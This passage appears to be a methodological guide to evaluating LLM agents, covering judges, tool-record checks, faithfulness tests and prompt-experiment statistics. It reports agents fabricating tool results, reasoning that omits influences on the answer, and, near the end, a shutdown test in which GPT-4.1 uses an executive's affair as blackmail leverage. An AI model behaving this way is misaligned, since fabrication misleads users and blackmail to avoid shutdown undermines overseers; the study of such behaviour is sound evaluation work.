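These scores are hard to interpret because the expected reply is always "yes". A model that said "yes" to everything would score 1.00, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from consistency. A low score could also mean that the model wrote a sound explanation despite the instruction and then judged it correctly. A better test would ask the same question about explanations known to be sound and subtract the rate of false "yes" replies, as Mohammadi does.

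### Agreement with human graders

Evaluators usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between the two sets of verdicts for chance, as does Fleiss' kappa, which Advani used for three judges.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gives a useful example. Gurram wrote a program to score agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. On 85 runs, the program and the majority of three human graders gave the same verdict in 67, or 79%. Given how often each accepted an answer, they would have agreed on about 55% by chance, so

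$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.79 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} \approx 0.53.$$

LLM judges are also sensitive to wording. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, and changing only the prompt moved a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39.

The program was more accurate than its moderate kappa of 0.53 would normally suggest. When Gurram checked the 18 disagreements between the program and the people against the correct tool results, the program was right in 16 and the people in none, with two unclear. The people had agreed closely with each other, but they had seen only descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", not the correct results. In eight of the disagreements, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

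A model whose scores agree well with people's can still be biased. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human reviewers' scores better than the reviewers matched each other, yet it had the strongest preference for confident wording.

### Comparing claims with the tool record

A program can check many claims without a judge by working out which tool result would support each claim and looking for that result in the trajectory. For the bridge answer, it finds "1930" and "two years" in the encyclopedia result, but finds no archive search. It therefore marks two of the three claims as supported and flags the third, which a judge reading only the answer would miss.

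Gurram's program passes a run only if the agent called the right tools with the right inputs, left any records in the right state, and reported only values that the correct results support. As in KlinikeBench, a run fails if any component fails. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy was 63.4% when Gurram matched its answers against words in the task descriptions, and 5.6% with the program. It ran no tool in 94% of these runs.

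Gurram also measured fabricated tool use, in which an agent reports a tool's result without running any tool. The table shows some of the 13 models.

| Model | Runs with fabricated tool use |
|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0% |
| o3-mini | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |

These are minimum rates, because the rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged. But the program that ran the agents caused much of the fabrication. Commercial models ran no tool in 469 runs, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The program accepted the answer and ended the run before running the tool, so the answer contained the result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% with its native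 interface. A developer could prevent many of these cases by making the model stop writing after it requests a tool.

The scoring method can also hide the effect of an experiment. Gurram secretly changed one input to the agent's first tool call, such as London to Manchester. This raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points when the program scored the answers, but by 2.5 points, which could be chance, when a panel of three LLM judges scored them. The judges could compare the answers only with the task descriptions, and might have done much better if they had also had the correct results.

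A program's verdicts can be wrong if its list of requirements is wrong. In 360 of 945 tasks, the tool calls that the benchmark listed as correct contradicted the question, so Gurram derived the requirements from the questions. With the benchmark's list, average accuracy would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%.

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses the tool record to check whether an agent looked in the right places. In one example, an agent searched a simulated company's files for a certain page and answered that it didn't exist. The page was in the files, but the agent had never opened it. Two LLM judges read only the question and the answer, and gave the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. One credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the software that held the page).

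GroundEval's combined score is

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{trajectory}})(1-v)^2,$$

where the weights $w_a$ and $w_t$ depend on the type of question and $v$ is the rate of access violations, such as opening a file that was off limits. For the missing page, the score was $0.3 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.273 \approx 0.19$. The published scores don't always follow the formula. In another example, the agent committed seven violations, but its reported score of 0.230 is exactly $0.6 \times 0.384$, with no penalty.

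Flynt presents GroundEval as a replacement for LLM judges, but the example doesn't establish that they need replacing, because the judges had seen neither the searches nor the correct answer. The agent's answer was also wrong, so simply comparing it with the reference would have caught the error.

Checks of this kind also miss some faults in reasoning. If the bridge agent had written "1933, because work began in 1930 and took two years", a program that only looks up claims would find both reasons in the record but miss that they add up to 1932. The record also can't show whether the agent relied on the encyclopedia or already knew the year.

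### Testing what a stated rule predicts

Some justifications imply a general rule. The rule in the bridge answer is roughly "add the length of the work to the start year, and confirm the result in a newspaper". An evaluator can apply this rule to other bridges and compare the answers it predicts with the agent's answers. If they match, the rule describes how the agent behaves, even if the answers are wrong.

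A rule can predict well and still name the wrong inputs. Suppose the agent really uses only the start year and the length of the work. As long as newspapers and the encyclopedia agree, the stated rule will predict every answer, although the agent never looks at a newspaper. To detect this, an evaluator can score the named inputs, or fields, separately. If $P$ is the share of named fields that the agent really uses, and $R$ is the share of used fields that the rule names, then

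$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Here $P = 2/3$ and $R = 1$, so the field F1 is 0.8, while the accuracy of the predictions is 100%.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false explanation that named unrelated fields, and some were not trained to explain their decisions. GPT-5.1 then guessed each model's rule from ten of that model's decisions, with or without the explanations, and GPT-4.1 applied the guessed rule to 90 other cases.

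| Model's explanations | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with them | Field F1 without them | Field F1 with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 60.1% | 80.5% |
| Misleading | 75.0% | 73.1% | 64.2% | 56.2% |

Faithful explanations raised field F1 by about 20 points but accuracy by only 9. A rule can use the right field but the wrong cutoff, such as a risk score of 80 instead of 70. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy by only 2 points, which could be chance, so accuracy alone might not reveal a false explanation. Some of the false explanations may have had less effect on GPT-5.1 because it was also given ten real decisions that didn't fit them.

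Zhong and colleagues could calculate field F1 because they had chosen the hidden rules. With an ordinary agent, the evaluator has to find out which fields matter, for instance by changing one at a time. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a related test for single answers, in which a second model reads the stated reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. For example, if the bridge entry gave 1931 as the start year, the agent's stated reasons would imply the answer 1933.

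### Changing the evidence or the reasoning

In a faithfulness test, the evaluator actually edits the encyclopedia entry to give 1934 as the start year and runs the agent again. If the agent answers "1936" and cites 1934, its answer has changed along with its reasons. If it cites 1934 but still answers "1932", the answer didn't come from the entry. The agent might also answer "1932" and explain that the entry seems unreliable, and that explanation could be faithful. The evaluator therefore has to read the new reasons as well as compare the answers.

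Researchers often test reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, by adding a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) asks a model a multiple-choice question without a hint, then asks it again with a line stating that a Stanford professor favors a different option. It keeps only the cases in which the model switches to that option, and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

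*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a hint test on 12 reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it had influenced the answer, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend on the scoring method. GPT-OSS-120B was 3.9 points ahead of OLMo-3.1-32B-Think with a Claude Sonnet judge, but 22.8 points ahead with a second scoring method.

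*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A model might leave out the professor but accurately report other reasons for its answer. The test shows that the reasoning omitted one influence, but not that the rest of it is false.

Researchers can also edit the reasoning. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one, runs the agent from that point and compares the answers. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) changes an intermediate result and checks whether the model passes the changed version to its tool. In the bridge example, researchers would change "work took two years" to "work took five years" and see whether the agent now answers "1935".

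If the model still answers "1932" after an error is planted in its reasoning, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if changing the reasoning affects the output and the output takes a consistent position throughout. To allow for corrections, it accepts a change of position if the model identifies the step it rejects.

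A simple version of the test for agents that take actions is to remove the evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents sometimes acted even when researchers withheld the decisive evidence, and that a conflicting claim from the person making the request affected them more than missing evidence did. An agent that acts the same way without the evidence probably didn't rely on it, even if its explanation cites it.

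The wording of instructions can affect how closely an agent's answer follows from its stated reasons. In 13.9% of decisions in the poker experiments in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, the agent restated a rule, estimated the inputs correctly and then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. Instructing the agent to apply the rule mechanically lowered the rate to 6.8%.

### When a new prompt changes only the style

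Suppose the developer adds "Explain your answer fully and confidently" to the bridge agent's system prompt. The agent makes the same single search and now writes: "The Marle Bridge definitely opened in 1932. Construction began in 1930 and lasted two full years, and press coverage from May 1932 clearly confirms the opening ceremony." The claims and evidence are the same as before, so the justification is no better, but an LLM judge might raise its score from 3 to 4 out of 5 because it is longer and more confident.

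To measure this effect, the evaluator can rewrite the old answer in the new style without changing its claims. If $J$ is the judge's score, $a$ the old answer, $b$ the new one and $a'$ the rewritten old answer, then

$$J(b) - J(a) = \left[J(a') - J(a)\right] + \left[J(b) - J(a')\right].$$

The first bracket is the effect of style, and the second is the effect of any change in content. If the rewritten old answer also scores 4, the whole gain came from style. The evaluator must check that the rewriting preserved the claims, since adding or removing a word like "probably" can change what an answer asserts.

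The judge should also not know which prompt produced which answer. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge that could use tools checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but failed the run because of a false note from a supposed expert. Its score was 0.70 with the note and 0.99 without it. This is only one case, but it suggests that a judge can be misled even when it has access to the evidence. An evaluator should therefore not show the judge the system prompt, the name of the condition or any note on whether the answer was right.

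A judge that compares two answers side by side should receive them in both orders. Zarei and colleagues found that judges that had to pick a winner reversed their verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs when the order changed. Allowing ties and having the judge assess each criterion before deciding reduced disagreements between the two orders by 44% to 65%.

Telling a model how many words to write is not enough to match length. When Zarei and colleagues asked four models for a specific number of words, between 7% and 60% of first drafts came within a tenth of the target, depending on the model. A program then counted the words and sent drafts back until they fitted. If a new prompt leads an agent to search the archive as well, the agent has more evidence to report, and a strict word limit might force it to leave that evidence out.

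Checking claims one at a time avoids much of this problem. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were more precise when they assessed one criterion per call instead of a whole checklist, though this costs more. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) splits an explanation into separate claims, records the evidence for each and tests the uncertain ones with tools. With this method, both bridge answers score the same, with two of three claims supported.

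Besides measuring the share of supported claims, the evaluator has to check whether those claims lead to the answer. Otherwise an agent could reach 100% by giving one true but irrelevant reason. In the bridge example, the supported claims do lead to the answer, since 1930 plus two years is 1932, and the agent could have left out the newspaper.

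## Designing an experiment that separates the three effects

A developer can use one experiment to measure how changing an instruction affects turns used, accuracy and justifications, as long as every run provides data on all three.

Suppose the Marle Bridge developer has 100 local-history questions and two candidate instructions. Instruction A tells the agent to check each claim against a source before it answers. Instruction B tells it to answer as soon as it is confident. The developer runs every combination of the choices below.

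| Choice | In this experiment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A and B | They are what the developer wants to compare |
| Wordings | 8 of each instruction | The result doesn't depend on one phrasing |
| Turn limits | 4, 8 and 16 | The instruction may matter more when turns are scarce |
| Questions | The same 100 throughout | Neither instruction gets easier questions |
| Repeats | 2 | Identical runs can end differently |

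That makes 2 × 8 × 3 × 100 × 2 = 9,600 runs. To reduce this to 2,400, the developer can give each question only two of the eight wordings of each instruction, rotating them so that every wording covers 25 questions.

The model, its effort setting, the tools and the program's behavior at the turn limit stay the same in every run. The developer also has to tell the agent its limit in every run or in none. Running the combinations in random order helps, because a company can change a hosted model without notice. If all the runs with instruction A came first, such a change would look like an effect of the instruction.

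### Several wordings of each instruction

If the developer tests only one wording each of instructions A and B, a difference in accuracy could come from the wording rather than the instruction. Suppose accuracy varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Comparing one wording of A with one of B then gives a standard error of at least $\sqrt{2} \times 4 \approx 5.7$ points, however many runs there are. With eight wordings of each instruction, the part of the error due to wording falls to $\sqrt{2 \times 4^2/8} = 2$ points.

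Rewording a prompt can reverse a result. In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), models simulated how 224 people would behave under two housing conditions, first with one prompt and then with a paraphrase. With DeepSeek V3.2, the effect of housing on overdoses had the same direction under both prompts for all 224 people, but with GPT-OSS-120B this was true for only 32% of them. Some mismatches may be trivial, because a change from no effect to a tiny one also counts as a mismatch.

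The wordings have to be equivalent, though, and researchers sometimes stretch the term. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, had six models play Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, under five "nearly equivalent" prompts. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau. If two rankings agree on the order of $n_c$ pairs of models and disagree on $n_d$, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{n_c + n_d}.$$

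Six models make 15 pairs, so if the two models swap places in three of those pairs, $\tau = (12-3)/15 = 0.6$. A negative value means most pairs swapped. Xie and colleagues found that models often changed places between prompts, and they attribute this to minor differences in wording.

One prompt addresses a gladiator and calls for "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance". Another welcomes a sage to a temple and describes folding as letting go of bad outcomes. The rules and permitted moves are the same, but the prompts suggest different attitudes to risk, which matter in a betting game, so they are closer to five different instructions than to five wordings of the same instruction. Some reversals could also be due to chance, so a fair test would compare the tau between prompts with the tau between repeated tournaments under the same prompt.

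Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a useful rule for prompts that ask a model to rate texts: a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument rather than a rewording. Kishore recommends using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before the experiment starts. Kishore also suggests varying the output format, but this is bad advice for agents because formatting instructions can stop them from calling a tool.

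*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) used part of this design. The researchers asked models to divide $10 between themselves and another participant, and tested eight system prompts, each with ten neutral wordings of the request and ten repeats. Some of the longer system prompts made several models more generous. However, each system prompt had only one phrasing, so the researchers averaged over wordings of the request but not of the system prompt.

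### Crossing the instructions with the limits

Because it tests every combination, this factorial design can reveal interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

In *Much Ado about Prompting* (PLOS One, 2026), for example, Çelebi and Penczynski made about 703,000 requests to four models to classify messages from economics experiments. In one task, the models judged how strategically the writers of 493 messages were reasoning. The table gives GPT 5.4's accuracy.

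| Prompt | Without worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instructions | 47.4% | 84.8% |
| Full instructions written for human annotators | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Adding examples raised accuracy by 37.4 points with the short instructions and by less than 3 points with the full ones. A researcher who tested examples with only one set of instructions would have concluded that examples are essential or that they hardly matter, depending on which set they used.

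Turn limits could interact with an instruction in the same way. An instruction to check every claim might improve accuracy when the agent has 16 turns, but reduce it when the agent has only four and runs out before it can answer. An experiment that removes one line of the prompt at a time and keeps the turn limit fixed can't detect this interaction.

Çelebi and Penczynski also varied the formatting, framing and phrasing of the prompts. These changes sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and they mattered least with the full instructions and the larger models. Since the researchers counted only results with p < 0.001, they may have missed some real effects. For example, if two prompts lead to different results on a fifth of the 493 messages, their accuracy must differ by nearly 7 points to meet that threshold. However, paraphrasing changed accuracy by less than 1 point when the prompt had no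 examples, which supports their view that wording matters little, at least for models without tools.

### Repeated runs and more tasks

Agents behave differently from run to run even when their input is the same. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models each perform 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. Although the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, the models averaged 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool calls per ten runs. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. The final texts were identical less than 5% of the time, so the developer can't assume that one run's justification is typical.

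A one-word difference can decide whether an agent succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by Qwen3-32B to fix the same software problem with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then the model wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. It searched different places after that, and only the second attempt succeeded.

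Across 60,000 attempts on a set of 500 software tasks, an agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst pass through the set. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes nine passes per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

The problem is worse with a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results from identical runs typically varied by more than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. With only three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

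More repeats are not always the best use of the money. For $N$ tasks with $R$ runs each, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of the average score as

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in difficulty between tasks and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repeating each task reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both. In their test of 16 models on 99 programming problems, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%.

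Those models wrote each program in one reply, and about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Agents may be less stable, which would make repeats more valuable. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of a coding agent with the same setup gave mixed results on 16 of 32 test points. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that stability depends on the model and the difficulty of the task, so it is worth measuring in a small pilot. Two or three runs per task are enough for a first estimate.

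The analysis doesn't count repeated runs of a question as new tasks, because five runs of one question provide much less information about other questions than one run each of five questions. When Zhou and colleagues treated all their runs as independent, their confidence intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems.

### What to record, and what to do with unfinished runs

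For every run, the developer records how many turns the agent used, whether its answer is right, whether its justification is supported, and whether the program stopped it. If the developer also records tool calls, they can apply the call-frequency identity later.

A change to the prompt can strongly affect one outcome and barely affect another. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples for each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in the ideas' originality but 4% of the variation in their number. Several prompts added new strategies, such as a creative persona, so the 36% does not measure the effect of wording alone.

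Runs that reach the limit have to stay in the analysis. Suppose the program cuts off 30 of 100 runs at a limit of four turns, and 56 of the other 70 are right. At a limit of 16, it cuts off five, and 68 of the other 95 are right. Accuracy at the short and long limits is 80% and 72% among finished runs, but 56% and 68% among all runs. Dropping the unfinished runs reverses the result because runs on hard questions are more likely to exceed a short limit.

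An unfinished run without an answer counts as wrong and unsupported. Its turn count is a minimum, since the agent would have continued. The developer should therefore report both the average number of turns and the share of runs that the program stopped.

The judge that scores the justifications also adds noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that success rates varied across complete reruns of two agents, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Rejudging unchanged trajectories from the same two models, in a different setup, gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. These estimates are rough because each comes from only three repeats, but much of the apparent variation in the agent may come from the judge. Scoring some trajectories twice would show how much the judge contributes.

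### A regression with random effects

Averages for each instruction are a good start, but a regression can use all the runs while allowing for differences between questions and wordings. For accuracy, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 I L + u_q + v_w.$$

- $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. The left-hand side is its log-odds, which can take any value, whereas $p$ has to stay between 0 and 1.
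- $I$ is 0 for instruction A and 1 for B, so $\beta_1$ is the effect of switching to B at a limit of eight turns.
- $L$ is −1, 0 or 1 for limits of 4, 8 or 16 turns, so $\beta_2$ is the effect of doubling the limit under A.
- $\beta_3$ is the interaction, the extra effect of doubling the limit under B.
- $u_q$ is the random effect of question $q$. It is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones.
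- $v_w$ is the random effect of wording $w$. It is positive for wordings that work better than the average wording of the same instruction.
- $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of a right answer under A at eight turns, for an average question and wording.

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the log-odds rise from 0.85 to 1.27, a difference of about 0.42. Using $L$ as a single number assumes that each doubling of the limit has the same effect on the log-odds. If accuracy levels off, giving each limit its own term is better.

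The terms $u_q$ and $v_w$ are random effects because the regression treats the questions and wordings as samples from larger sets. It models each group of effects as normally distributed around zero and estimates the spread. Without $v_w$, hundreds of runs under one wording that happened to work well would look like strong evidence for an instruction. Yagubyan acknowledges that random effects for tasks would have suited his data better than the simpler analysis he used.

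An instruction may also help on some questions and hurt on others. Adding a term $b_q I$, called a random slope, lets the instruction's effect vary by question. The regression in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a random slope for the effect of asking a model to lie. Leaving out such a term can make a result look too certain. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), one change to a labelling prompt had an estimated effect of 2.7 points, which was highly significant in a regression with a single effect for all models. The estimate was still 2.7 points when the effect could vary by model, but it was no longer significant.

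Even eight wordings give only a rough estimate of how much wordings differ. In Kishore's simulated data, four prompts produced an estimated variance of 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

The developer can fit the same regression to supported justifications. The number of turns used needs a different version, because it is a count and the turn limit caps it.

### A pilot with 100 runs per instruction

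Suppose the developer starts with a pilot of 100 runs per instruction, all with the same turn limit.

| Outcome | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and supported | 50 | 42 |
| Right but unsupported | 20 | 36 |
| Wrong but supported | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 25 | 19 |

Accuracy rises from 70% under A to 78% under B, while the share of supported justifications falls from 55% to 45%. The agent might be answering from memory more often under B, which would produce more correct answers with less evidence to support them.

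If the runs are independent, the standard errors of the two differences are

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{100}} \approx 0.062$$

and

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.070.$$

The 95% confidence intervals for the changes in accuracy (−4 to +20 points) and supported justifications (−24 to +4 points) both include zero, so neither change is established.

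The clearest change is in right but unsupported answers, which rise by 16 points with a standard error of about 6. But the developer picked out this row after seeing the table, and a test of all four rows together gives p ≈ 0.09, so the rise is a good hypothesis to test in the next experiment.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between $p_A$ and $p_B$ at the usual 5% level, the developer needs about

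$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

independent runs per instruction. If the true differences are as large as those in the pilot, that is about 470 runs for accuracy and 390 for supported justifications.

Pairing can reduce these numbers. The developer runs the same 100 questions under both instructions and looks only at the questions where the results differ. McNemar's test, which Çelebi and Penczynski used throughout, checks whether one instruction does better on more of these questions than chance would explain. In each row below, accuracy still rises from 70% to 78%.

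| Right only under B | Right only under A | Standard error | p-value (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 15 | 6.1 points | 0.26 |
| 14 | 6 | 4.4 points | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 points | 0.04 |

The first row approximates the case where success under one instruction is independent of success under the other, so pairing gains almost nothing. The pilot would settle the accuracy question only if results under the two instructions differed on at most 12 of the 100 questions. For supported justifications, the maximum is 20.

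Agents that often change their answers between identical runs will exceed these numbers. Zhou and colleagues estimate that even an experiment with 99 paired problems can't reliably detect a prompt effect below about 5 points. Repeating each question and comparing its average success under A and B would reduce the noise from inconsistent answers.

### Many comparisons

Comparing the two instructions at three turn limits on three outcomes takes nine tests. If the instructions had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/9 \approx 0.0056$. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so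 on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

The developer can also choose a few main comparisons before the experiment. Correcting for three comparisons would raise the number of independent runs needed per instruction to about 620 for accuracy and 520 for supported justifications.

Correction matters even more when a program generates the prompt variations. Prism, a system built on Claude Code, automates such experiments. One agent proposes exact edits to a prompt, another runs the versions, and a third compares the results without access to the hypothesis or the names of the conditions. Prism also checks that each edit changed the prompt, because a failed text replacement would produce two identical prompts and the instruction would appear to have no effect.

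In one investigation, Prism used a test in which an AI assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Prism either removed a sentence encouraging the assistant to work independently or, to control for prompt length, replaced it with a neutral sentence of about the same length. With 40 runs of GPT-4.1 per version, one of 12 comparisons had p = 0.048, which rose to 0.58 after correction for multiple comparisons.

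Prism also found that the test undercounts blackmail because it counts only threats sent to the executive himself. Removing three instructions together reduced the test's blackmail score from 78% to 26%, with 50 runs per version. But the share of runs in which GPT-4.1 used the affair as leverage fell only from 96% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without those instructions, the model mostly revealed the affair to colleagues who could pressure the executive.

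### Scoring only the correct answers

Judging justifications only when the answer is right means comparing different questions under A and B, because the instruction affects which questions the agent gets right. In the pilot, 50 of 70 right answers (71%) were supported under A and 42 of 78 (54%) under B, but this gap may partly reflect the difference in questions.

An instruction C might leave all of A's right answers and justifications unchanged, but also lead the agent to guess correctly on eight questions that it got wrong without support under A. Then 50 of 78 right answers would be supported, or 64%. That is 7 points lower than under A, although no justification has got worse. The share of all runs that are both right and supported would still be 55%.

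The error can also hide a decline, because if an instruction makes the agent fail on hard questions that it used to answer correctly but with weak reasons, the remaining correct answers will look better supported.

Comparing only the questions that the agent answers correctly under both instructions keeps the questions the same, but it leaves out those where the instruction changed the answer. Reporting all four outcomes for every run is safer. In the pilot, the share of supported justifications also falls among all runs, so the different mix of right answers can't fully explain the drop.

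### Adjusting for turns used

Suppose the developer finds that an instruction increases both turns and accuracy, and wants to know whether the extra turns caused the gain. Adding turns used to the regression and checking whether the instruction's effect disappears can give a badly wrong answer, because the instruction and the difficulty of the question both affect the length of a run.

In the following invented case, instruction D makes every run four turns longer than instruction A does, but has no effect on accuracy.

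| Questions | Turns under A | Turns under D | Accuracy under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 8 | 90% |
| Hard | 8 | 12 | 50% |

Among runs of eight turns, accuracy is 50% under A and 90% under D. Adjusting for turns would falsely show a 40-point gain from D, because it compares hard questions under A with easy ones under D.

A random effect for each question largely fixes the problem in this example, but it doesn't account for differences that arise during a run. For instance, a misleading first search result can make the run longer and the answer more likely to be wrong. Yagubyan found that combinations of model and task with more consistent tool sequences had higher accuracy (90% against 61%), but a difficult task could reduce both consistency and accuracy. Bertolazzi and colleagues linked positive tests to failure, but their analysis did not account for differences between hidden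 categories. An experiment would have to change the models' testing strategy to show that the strategy caused the failures.

The developer can control the turn limit directly. The crossed design runs every question under every limit, so a difference in accuracy between limits can't come from differences between the questions. This measures the effect of the limit, which is not quite the same as the effect of taking more turns, because an agent that knows its limit may plan differently from the start.

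If the agent doesn't know the limit, raising it from 8 to 16 turns can affect only the runs that would have continued past eight. Suppose these are 20% of all runs and overall accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. The average gain in those runs is then $0.06/0.20 = 0.30$, or 30 percentage points. To find out how much of that gain comes from letting the agent finish, the developer can repeat the comparison with a program that asks the agent for an answer when it reaches the limit.
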